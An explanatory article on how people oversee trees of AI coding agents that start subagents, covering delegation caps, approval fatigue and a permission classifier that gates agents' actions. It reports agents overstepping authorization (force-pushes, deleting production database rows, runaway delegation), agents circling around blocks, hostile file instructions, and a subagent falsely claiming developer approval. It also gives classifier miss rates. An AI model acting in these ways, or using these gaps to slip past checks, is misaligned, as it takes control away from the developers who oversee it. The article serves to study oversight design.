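# Human oversight of AI agents that spawn and delegate to subagents

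## Trees of agents and the person at the top

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by taking actions and reading the results. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next edit. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from older automation by this adaptive choice of steps. Because an agent does not follow a set plan, it can handle more varied situations, but it is often somewhat less reliable.

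Many agents can also start other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts, and a subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. When subagents start their own subagents, the agents form a delegation tree. The root agent, at the top of the tree, is the only one that a person instructs directly. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has allowed such nesting since June 2026, according to the company's release notes, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026).

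An overseer is a person or model that judges an agent's work and can correct or stop it. Overseeing a tree of agents is harder than overseeing one agent because the person talks to the root agent, while subagents do much of the work.

### How one agent starts another, and why

In Claude Code, an agent starts a subagent by calling a tool, much as it does to read a file, and includes a written task message in the call. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same software, this message is the only content the calling agent passes to the subagent, and only the subagent's final message returns. The files the subagent read, the commands it ran and the approaches that failed stay in its own conversation.

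Developers want this narrowness. A long job fills a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, with search results and logs. A subagent starts with a fresh window, reads dozens of files and returns a paragraph. Several subagents can also run in parallel, so independent subtasks take only as long as the slowest one. Each subagent can have its own instructions and tools. For example, a reviewer with no editing tool cannot damage the files it reviews.

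Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives another reason to use subagents, one that bears on oversight. A subagent that never saw the main conversation can check the work without inheriting the assumptions made there. The guide also notes that subagents require extra computation and add "a layer of indirection between the developer and the work".

The model usually decides when to delegate and to how many subagents, and it can decide badly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that early versions of a research system started 50 subagents for simple queries. The engineers addressed this largely through the wording of prompts, including a rule that each subagent needs an objective, an output format and guidance on which tools and sources to use.

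### One migration, six agents

Suppose a developer asks the root agent to move a billing program from Python to TypeScript. The developer also tells it that every new invoice must match the old one to the cent and that no agent may touch the live customer database.

The root agent starts three subagents: a mapper to list which files depend on which, a translator to rewrite the invoice code, and a tester to turn the old tests into ones that run against both versions. Each receives its task message, its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file, a snapshot of the state of the code and a set of tools. None of them receives what the developer wrote to the root agent. (Claude Code also has a special kind of subagent, a "fork", that copies the whole conversation.) The condition about cents therefore reaches the translator only if the root agent repeats it or the project's instruction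 file contains it. Anthropic's manual page *Create custom subagents* advises restating any rule that a subagent must follow.

The translator finds that the invoice code has two parts, taxes and discounts, and starts a subagent for each. It writes their task messages from the one it received, because it never saw the developer's original request. The subagents therefore work from a request that has been rewritten twice.

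The subagents then report back up the tree. The tax subagent notices that Python's rounding function rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, while the usual function in the new language rounds it up. It uses the usual function and mentions the difference near the end of its report. The translator reads that report and the one on discounts, and tells the root agent that the invoice code is done, apart from a small rounding issue. The root agent combines three reports into one and tells the developer that the migration is complete.

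Whether the developer hears about the rounding depends on two summaries, both written without the tax subagent's work in view. Every task passed down or report passed up is a handoff, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that after several handoffs critical details are "often lost or summarized away". Researchers have since tried to measure this loss.

According to Anthropic, a panel in the developer's terminal shows the running subagents as a tree, with a count of descendants beside each one that has any. The developer can open a row, read that subagent's transcript (the full record of its steps), send it a message or stop it. When a background subagent needs permission for an action, the request appears in the main session under that subagent's name. But the row of a subagent that finishes successfully disappears at once, and only the translator's own summary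 returns from its whole branch. The transcripts stay on disk for 30 days by default, but the developer has to think of opening them.

Larger runs show the person even less by default. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which the model writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. The person confirms the plan the first time a workflow starts and receives a single combined answer at the end.

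### Depth, fan-out and the size of the tree

The depth of a tree is the number of subagent layers below the root agent, and an agent's fan-out is the number of subagents it starts directly. The tree for the billing migration has a depth of 2. Its root agent has a fan-out of 3 and the translator has a fan-out of 2, which makes five subagents in all.

If every agent above the bottom layer starts b subagents, the first layer holds b of them, the next b², and so on. A tree of depth d then holds

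b + b² + ... + b^d

subagents, which for b greater than 1 equals b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1). With five children at each of three layers, that is 5 + 25 + 125 = 155.

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 39 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |

Depth increases the number of subagents more than width does. Starting from 155 subagents, one more child per agent gives 258, while one more layer gives 780. Of the original 155, 125 are in the last layer, farthest from the person. The root agent receives only five reports, and the other 150 go to other subagents. A finding from the bottom layer is rewritten three times, the last time by the root agent, before a person reads it, and it could be lost in any of those rewrites.

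Real trees are seldom this regular, because agents delegate where a task splits, and products cap both depth and the number of children per agent. The caps can still allow large trees. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the documentation of another agent program, OpenClaw, gives a default depth of 5. With five children per agent, the formula yields 3,905, though a separate limit on how many agents run at once keeps the working number lower. The formula counts each place in the tree once, but over a long session new agents replace those that finish, so the total that took part may be higher.

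### What can weaken as the tree grows

Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." It helps the person at the top to distinguish four possible losses, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious thing the person at the top can lose is sight of what the agents did. In the billing migration, keeping track mostly takes effort, since the developer could read five transcripts in an afternoon. With 155, the transcripts still exist, but hardly anyone will read them.

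The person's conditions can also be lost or change meaning as they pass down the tree, because each orchestrator writes task messages from its own understanding of the task. A developer who read every transcript would see everything the agents did, but might still find that no agent below the root had ever received the rule about cents.

Limits on authority can loosen in several ways. A subagent may have more access than its work requires. In Anthropic's software, for example, a subagent whose definition lists no tools gets every tool available to subagents. The opposite policy, permission narrowing, gives a subagent no more authority than its part of the task needs. Limits also loosen when one agent's message is treated as the person's consent. Claude Code now labels each subagent's report as carrying no authority from the user, and no agent's message can approve a pending request. According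 to the Anthropic release notes of June 2026, messages relayed from other agents "no longer carry user authority", which implies that they once did. People can also loosen limits unintentionally. If the developer answers one background subagent's request with an approval for the rest of the session, that approval applies to every agent in the session, including the root agent.

Finally, people may lose the ability to say who is answerable. Suppose a wrong invoice goes out. The tax subagent chose the rounding, the translator shortened the warning, the root agent declared the job complete and the developer accepted it. Investigators can reconstruct that sequence from the transcripts, for as long as they exist, but not determine from them which person or company should answer for the error. Reid and colleagues expect that people will have fewer chances for direct oversight as they hand decisions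 to networks of agents, and that gaps in governance may open in the interactions between agents.

### Checking the result and watching the work

An overseer can test the finished result without looking at how the agents produced it (an outcome check), or inspect the steps they take while they work (process monitoring). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a related distinction between an agent's transcript and its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

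For the billing program, an outcome check could run a thousand old orders through both versions and compare the invoices. This would expose the rounding error if at least one order came to an exact half cent. The check's main appeal is that it would take about as much work for 155 subagents as for five. But it would miss a subagent that looked something up in the live customer database, because the invoices would be the same. Someone would have to inspect the subagents' steps to find that, and the number of steps grows with the number of agents.

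*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a migration that used both methods to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, and in 11 days they produced a change that added more than a million lines, which no person was going to read in full. Scripts gave each piece of work to one agent and then to at least two reviewing agents, which saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it.

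The main check on the outcome was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on some platforms. Because the suite is written in a third language, it could test both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform, after confirming that the tests had in fact run. Nineteen known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) still turned up, and the team has fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a built-in sanity check, but the Rust version of that check is removed from the released program, along with any code inside it that the program needs.

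Sumner also watched the process, reading the workflows' output for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved changes. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, agents started writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, and a new rule for the reviewing agents stopped this within hours. If Sumner had only run a test suite at the end, such problems would have shown up as test failures, if at all, and he would have had to guess their causes.

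Anthropic's account of this migration and a second one sums up the lesson as "Review loop results, not code", meaning that people should look for patterns in the failures and correct the procedure that produced them. The second migration, by Mike Krieger of Anthropic, started without a ready-made test suite to check the result. Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through the old and new programs and compared the results. After all seven passed, a broader set of tests that Claude designed ran for four nights and still found small faults. Anthropic also recommends trying any such test on deliberately broken code first, to make sure it fails. These are a company's accounts of its own product, and nobody repeated either migration with one of the two methods removed, so the accounts don't show how much each method contributed. They do give reason not to treat a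 passed test as proof that nothing went wrong.

Span of control is the most agents one overseer can supervise at an acceptable error rate. It depends on the method as well as the overseer, since a person who runs one test on the finished program can supervise far more agents than a person who reads every transcript.

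## Claude Code and OpenClaw: limits on how deep and wide agents may delegate

Claude Code has limited how many levels deep agents can delegate, how many subagents can run at once, and how many can start in a session. After Anthropic let subagents start their own subagents in June 2026, it revised the limits on four dates within about two months and gave reasons for only some of the changes.

### How Claude Code's defaults changed

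Claude Code began letting subagents start their own subagents in version 2.1.172, in the week of 8–12 June. Anthropic capped these chains at five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". According to Anthropic's (2026) Claude Code changelog, subagents began to run in the background by default on 1 July, so an agent can keep working and start more subagents before the first has finished. An entry for 7 July describes agents as "less likely to re-delegate their entire task to another subagent". Some agents had evidently been doing this, which adds a handoff and another agent to run without splitting any work.

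On 17 July Anthropic added a cap of 200 on the total number of subagents one session could start, meant "to stop runaway delegation loops". Clearing the conversation reset the count.

Version 2.1.217 followed on 21 July with two more restrictions. No more than 20 subagents could run at once, which Anthropic said was meant to prevent a single message from starting an unbounded number of background agents. Subagents could also no longer start their own subagents unless the user changed a setting, a restriction for which Anthropic gave no reason. In *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) classed this as a breaking change because anyone who relied on several layers of subagents now had to enable them. The same version fixed the spending limit, which had failed to stop background subagents.

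Nesting was off by default for only three days. On 24 July Anthropic raised the default depth to 3, with the note "(was 1)" and no explanation. The same release made a new model, Claude Opus 5, the default in its class. It also let programs that read Claude Code's output receive text from the second layer of subagents and below for the first time. Either change might have made Anthropic more comfortable with nesting, but the company has not linked either one to the new default.

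On 7 August Anthropic removed the cap of 200 agents per session so that long sessions could keep starting new ones. The defaults were then three layers, 20 subagents running at once and no limit on the total per session. Anthropic's documentation from late November gives the same defaults.

### What happens at a limit

Claude Code enforces the depth limit by withholding the Agent tool, which starts subagents, from subagents in the third layer. This is firmer than a prompt instruction, which a model may overlook. In the billing migration, the translator is in the first layer and the tax subagent is in the second. The tax subagent could start another subagent to study rounding rules, but that third-layer subagent would have to do all its work itself and return a single summary. A fork, which copies its parent's whole conversation, still has the Agent tool in its list at the limit, but any call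 to it returns an error.

The user can set a different depth, and a setting of 1 turns nesting off. A developer can also stop a particular subagent from delegating by leaving the Agent tool out of its definition. If a developer runs the root agent from a custom definition, that definition can list the types of subagent the root agent may start. Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

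When 20 subagents are already running, the tool remains available, but new calls fail with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), the model then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit. New calls succeed once the number of running subagents falls below the limit.

A person can have many more than 20 agents at work without changing the setting, because the cap has several exceptions. Claude Code does not enforce it in sessions that use a mode called ultracode. Forks that the user starts by hand and finished subagents that are resumed count toward the cap but are not blocked by it, so they can push the count above 20. Separate limits apply to scripted workflows, which can run hundreds of agents, and to "agent teams", which are groups of sessions that one Claude session starts and supervises.

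### What a subagent is given and what it returns

An ordinary subagent starts with what the subagents in the billing migration received, plus some details of its environment and the full text of any "skills" (reusable instructions for a kind of task) listed in its definition. If it can send messages and other agents in the session have names, it also gets a list of those names. It has no access to the notes kept between sessions for the main conversation.

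Two built-in subagents, Explore (which searches code) and Plan, skip the project's instruction files to save time and money. Anthropic argues that they don't need most of the rules, because the main conversation has the full instructions when it reads their results. This argument is weaker when one subagent starts another. If the translator starts an Explore subagent, the translator reads the result. It normally has the project's instruction files, but it never saw the developer's request.

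By default, a nested subagent also runs on the same model as the subagent that started it. If a developer assigns a small, cheap model to a reviewer in the first layer, everything the reviewer delegates may run on that model too, even when the root agent runs on a much stronger one.

Apart from forks, subagents have no tool for asking the user a question. Claude Code removes it even if the subagent's definition lists it. Permission requests still reach the user, so the tax subagent can ask to run a command, but not whether "matching" means matching to the cent. It can guess, mention the doubt in its report or, if it has the messaging tool, ask another agent, which may not know either. Whether the user gets a chance to clear up a misunderstanding then depends on an agent higher in the tree noticing it.

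In an interactive session, a subagent waits for the subagents it started to finish before it reports. When another program runs Claude Code without a person at the terminal, a background subagent reports directly to the main conversation if it outlasts its parent.

Opening a row in the terminal's tree of running subagents shows that subagent's siblings and direct children, with a path back to the main conversation. Since 6 November, the user has also been able to reopen the transcripts of some finished subagents from a list called "Earlier in this session".

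### Caps on each agent and caps on the whole session

OpenClaw allows deeper trees and counts agents differently. Its default is five layers, and each agent may have up to five active children. Because that limit applies separately to every agent above the last layer, a full tree has the 3,905 subagents calculated earlier.

By default, OpenClaw also limits child runs to eight at once, but it applies this limit to each spawning session separately. A nested orchestrator gets its own eight slots and takes none from the root. At the default settings, an agent reaches its limit of five children before it can use all eight slots. All 3,905 subagents could therefore be active together, with the 3,125 in the last layer working and many of the 780 above them waiting for reports.

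A real run would seldom come near this ceiling. Every agent in the first four layers would have to find five parts worth delegating at about the same time, and cost or the model provider's limits would probably keep the run below it. The ceiling is very sensitive to depth, so an administrator who lowers the depth from 5 to 2 reduces it from 3,905 to 30.

Claude Code's cap of 20 subagents running at once applies to the whole session, regardless of the tree's depth. If orchestrators count as running while they wait, a full tree with a fan-out of 2 and a depth of 3 fits under the cap, since it has 14 subagents. With a fan-out of 3 it would have 39, and some agents would have to wait for a free slot or do the work themselves. The total number of subagents over a session can still become large. If each subagent ran for ten minutes and was replaced immediately, 20 slots would allow 120 subagents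 an hour, or 960 over an eight-hour night.

OpenAI used to limit depth in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's earlier guide *Subagents*, from around June 2026, gave a default depth of 1 and a default cap of six open agent threads. It advised users to keep that depth unless they specifically needed recursive delegation, because a higher setting could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out", with more computation and longer waits. It added that the cap on threads did not remove "the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion".

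By September, OpenAI's documentation no longer listed a depth setting. It still lists a cap on the number of open subagent threads in a session. If the user doesn't set this cap, Codex chooses a number that the documentation does not specify. OpenAI also offers a separate multi-agent feature, still in beta, for developers who build their own applications. It has a default of three active subagents across the whole tree and no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents in a run.

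By default, subagents in Hermes Agent, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, cannot create their own subagents. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* says this "prevents runaway recursive delegation". Users can allow as many layers as they like, and the guide describes cost as the practical limit. Each parent can run ten children at once by default, so the number of agents multiplies with each layer, as it does in OpenClaw. The guide warns that three children per parent can produce 27 agents in the third layer. At the default of ten, that layer could hold 1,000.

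| Product | Default depth | Default limit on active subagents | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 | The whole session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 | Each agent's own children |
| Codex | No setting listed | Chosen by Codex | The whole session |
| OpenAI's multi-agent beta | No fixed limit | 3 | The whole tree |
| Hermes Agent | 1 | 10 | Each agent's own children |

Developers therefore disagree about how deeply agents may delegate. The figures in the third column can't be compared without the fourth, since OpenClaw's limit of 5 allows far more agents than Claude Code's limit of 20.

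### The case for letting subagents delegate

Anthropic allowed nesting again within days of turning it off. Nesting is useful because some tasks can be divided only after an agent has begun work on them. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. The root agent cannot plan those verifiers in advance because the reviewer has not yet found the problems.

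Suppose the reviewer finds 12 possible bugs. In a flat tree, it can check them itself, with the same assumptions that led it to report them, or return them all to the root agent, which then starts the verifiers and fills its own context window with their reports. With nesting, the reviewer starts 12 verifiers, one for each bug and each with a fresh context, and returns only the bugs they confirm. The root agent then has more room in its context window for the user's requirements.

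This could improve oversight as well as speed, but it also moves a decision away from the user. If a verifier dismisses a real bug, the root agent may never see it. In the flat version, the root agent would have received the full list of 12. A developer who wants both benefits can tell the reviewer to return the dismissed findings too, with a reason for each.

Nesting helps most where the parts are independent. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, when the task is small, or when several agents would compete to change the same thing. The billing program's taxes and discounts might be independent enough, unless the discount changes the taxable amount. Researchers have separately tested whether deeper delegation lets a model solve harder tasks, beyond keeping its context tidy.

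Nous Research is less enthusiastic about agents that start their own reviewers. It found that in benchmark runs where Hermes Agent answers one request and exits, most subagents reviewed the agent's own work and few did parallel work. Each one needed a new set of instructions and had to read the code again. Such runs now have a default limit of two subagents in total. Nous Research doesn't report how many mistakes the reviewers caught, so its finding shows that the reviews added work, but not whether they were worth having.

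### What a limit on numbers can control

Each limit protects users against a different kind of runaway growth. If every agent hands its whole task to a new subagent, Claude Code's depth limit ends the chain after three handoffs. If one agent responds to a message by starting 100 subagents, the cap of 20 stops most of them. But neither limit stops an agent that starts one subagent, waits for its report, rejects it and starts another, all night, because that tree never has more than one layer or one running subagent. The old cap of 200 would eventually have stopped it. A spending limit still can, if the user has set one, which makes the repair that Ishikawa noted in version 2.1.217 more important than it looks.

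A depth limit also helps the user by restricting how many times agents can rewrite a finding before the user reads it. Under the June 2026 cap, a report from the bottom layer could go through five rewrites, while the current default allows three.

Neither kind of cap reduces the amount of work. A subagent in the third layer that cannot delegate does the same work alone and produces a longer transcript. There are fewer agents and handoffs, but someone who wanted to inspect every step might have just as much to read. The cap of 20 spreads a large job over more time, which could help a person who watches the agents as they work but would make little difference to one who reads only the final summary.

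The defaults also don't seem to come from an estimate of how many agents a person can supervise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research justify their limits by citing runaway growth, cost, delay and predictability. None of the three cites a measurement of how many agents a person can follow, and such a measurement is unlikely to have led OpenAI to allow three active subagents in its beta and OpenClaw to allow thousands. Staying under the cap limits the number of running agents, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has understood their work or that an automated check has examined their reports.

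Limiting the number of subagents also doesn't limit what each one can do, and one with broad access could do more damage than 20 that can only read. If the user has told Claude Code to skip permission prompts in the main conversation, its subagents skip them too, even if their definitions set a stricter mode. A subagent without editing tools can still change files if it can run shell commands. In OpenClaw, every agent can fall back on a shared set of login credentials, and no setting prevents this.

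Even a small tree of agents can be hard to inspect if the product hides part of the record. In July, Vaughan (2026) reported in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* that Codex had begun to encrypt the instructions passed to subagents when it ran on certain models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Only OpenAI's servers held the key. A developer who opened the session history on their own computer could see that an agent had delegated a task and could read the subagent's output, but could not read its instructions. OpenAI had not explained the change. Users suspected that it wanted to keep competitors from training models on the instructions, and some proposed storing a readable copy beside the encrypted one. Without that copy, a developer whose only subagent returned a wrong result could not tell from the local record whether it had misread its instructions or received the wrong ones.

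## Approving agents' actions in Claude Code: people compared with a classifier

People who work with teams of robots have long asked how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built an answer from two quantities: the time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and the attention it then needs from a person. One person can supervise about

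(time unattended ÷ attention needed) + 1

robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain why. While the first robot works alone, the person can attend to as many others as there are periods of attention in that time, and the 1 stands for the first robot. Both papers call the result "fan-out", but it corresponds to an overseer's span of control rather than to the number of subagents that one agent starts.

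Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes before it needs a decision, and the person needs 4 minutes to understand the situation and reply. The formula gives 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents. The person spends 4 minutes on each of the other five and gets back to the first just as it stops again.

In practice the number is lower. A person who switches to another agent needs time to recall what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the biggest limit on how many robots a person could handle, however capable the robots became. If recalling takes 2 minutes, each agent needs 6 minutes of attention, and the person can handle 20 ÷ 6 + 1, or about four agents. Agents may also have to wait because several have stopped at once or because the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008)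 adds this waiting time to the attention time. If each agent waits 4 minutes on average, the person can handle 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3 agents, half the original number.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The longest delays, averaging more than four minutes, came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. Including the delays cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on how much of the work the software did. The 36% cut was for software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But even operators who mostly watched and vetoed left some problems unnoticed.

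How many machines a person can manage also depends on how much they trust them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how long a robot can work unaided and how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common versions of the formula both overestimated how many robots people managed, and the actual number fell further below the theoretical maximum as the gap between belief and ability grew. In the original example, a developer who checks every 10 minutes on an agent that could work for 20 can manage only 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5 agents.

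The formula also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently, which subagents often don't. In the billing migration, the translator can't finish until the tax and discount subagents report. And if a person has to approve individual commands, an agent can work unattended for only a few minutes. Suppose 20 subagents, Claude Code's default cap on the number running at once, each need an approval every two minutes. To keep up, the person would have to answer each request in about six seconds (120 ÷ 19), which is enough time to click "approve" but not to work out what most commands would change.

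### Approval fatigue

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and described approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

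If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reader would approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing commands one by one. As of June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to approving every command in advance. Another 5% had approved all shell commands outright, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

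Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks each action. Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic tested whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

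The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (right-hand column). Using them as a second line of defence after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

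Testers also did worse as their sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but other causes may have contributed. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap.

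The study's design limits how far the 13.6% generalizes. The testers worked in a test environment where they could not lose their own code or their employer's data, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes tend to look like a reasonable next step in the task.

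The published results also show only what share of the dangerous commands each side stopped, not what share of the harmless ones. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though an earlier test, described below, suggests that this one blocks few harmless actions. And Anthropic was testing its own product against the method it wanted to replace. Still, these flaws would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, so the classifier probably does catch more dangerous commands than people who answer a long series of prompts. The test didn't measure how well people do when they have only a few important actions to review and enough time to examine them.

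Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The result is consistent with the controlled test, but it is weaker evidence than the raw difference suggests.

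### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, some of which allow or forbid an action outright. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start subagents.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for leaving these out: the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page can't influence the classifier directly. However, the classifier also lacks context it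 may need. If the user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

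| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action that the first stage blocked, but it can't block one that the first stage allowed. It therefore greatly reduces interruptions but also lets more dangerous actions through.

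In the 52 overeager actions, an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate for these actions "the honest number". With about 9 misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

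In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the agent might try to do so with a force-push, which overwrites the code's history on a shared server. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tested changes to the classifier's instructions to fix such errors, but each change's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

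Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before the changes and 7% afterwards. The August announcement includes no new figure for real overeager actions. A tree of 20 agents will probably attempt more dangerous actions than a single agent, so the classifier would miss more of them even if its miss rate stayed the same.

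### When a person gets control back

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

Harmless actions could use up much of that allowance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless tool calls would produce an average of 20 mistaken blocks. A session with 20 busy subagents could reach 20 blocks in a day if subagents' blocks count towards the same total. The user would then get a prompt because the session was long, even if no agent had done anything suspicious.

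The limit on repeated blocks is now weaker when no person is available to answer. In March, Anthropic wrote that a run without a user interface would end after repeated blocks. According to its documentation from late November, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An agent can therefore keep trying to get around a restriction, with the classifier as the main obstacle.

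Users can also set limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared server until the developer lifts the restriction. The restriction exists only in the conversation, which the classifier rereads at every check, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee. Deny rules also apply to subagents, so the condition that no agent may touch the live customer database is better set as a deny rule than stated in the chat.

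### Why delegation needs its own check

To decide whether an action is authorised, the classifier mainly compares it with the user's messages. In a subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's task message takes the place of the user's messages, so anything the orchestrator asked for looks like something the user requested.

In the billing migration, the root agent might tell the mapper to query the live customer database to find out which tables the invoice code uses. A classifier that had only the mapper's conversation would find a clear instruction and a query that follows it. The instruction conflicts with the developer's prohibition, but that prohibition appears only in the root agent's conversation. Auto mode therefore checks the task message there, before the subagent starts, and can refuse to start it.

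While the subagent runs, each of its actions goes through the same process as the root agent's. Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode in the subagent's definition. The classifier also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

The last check comes when the subagent finishes. A harmless task can go wrong if the subagent reads a file containing hostile instructions and starts to follow them, so the classifier reviews the subagent's actions and final report before the agent above reads the report. At this point the classifier can only warn, so if it finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the report with a security warning at the top and the agent above decides what to do.

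The report is still labeled as having no authority from the user, whether or not auto mode is on. If the tax subagent writes, "The developer has approved access to the live database", the translator should treat this as the subagent's own claim. Claude Code also scans for text that imitates its own system messages and adds a marker line if a report mentions settings that turn off permission checks. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious.

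These checks make it harder for agents to gain authority as work is delegated down the tree, but they may weaken with depth. When the root agent starts the translator, the classifier can compare the task message with the developer's own words. When the translator starts the tax subagent, the message in the user's place is from the root agent, so if the check works the same way there, it compares one agent's wording with another's. A prohibition that the root agent left out would then be missing from both, unless it also appeared in the project's instruction file or a deny rule. None of the error rates above is specific to handoffs, at any depth.

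### Errors that a permission check doesn't look for

The classifier checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions. It probably wouldn't flag the tax subagent's rounding error, because the subagent was only editing project files, as the developer wanted. Those edits normally skip the classifier.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh found similar errors during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team there was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks by methods that scientists would accept. The fieldwork covers three ways for people to oversee agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering them before they start.

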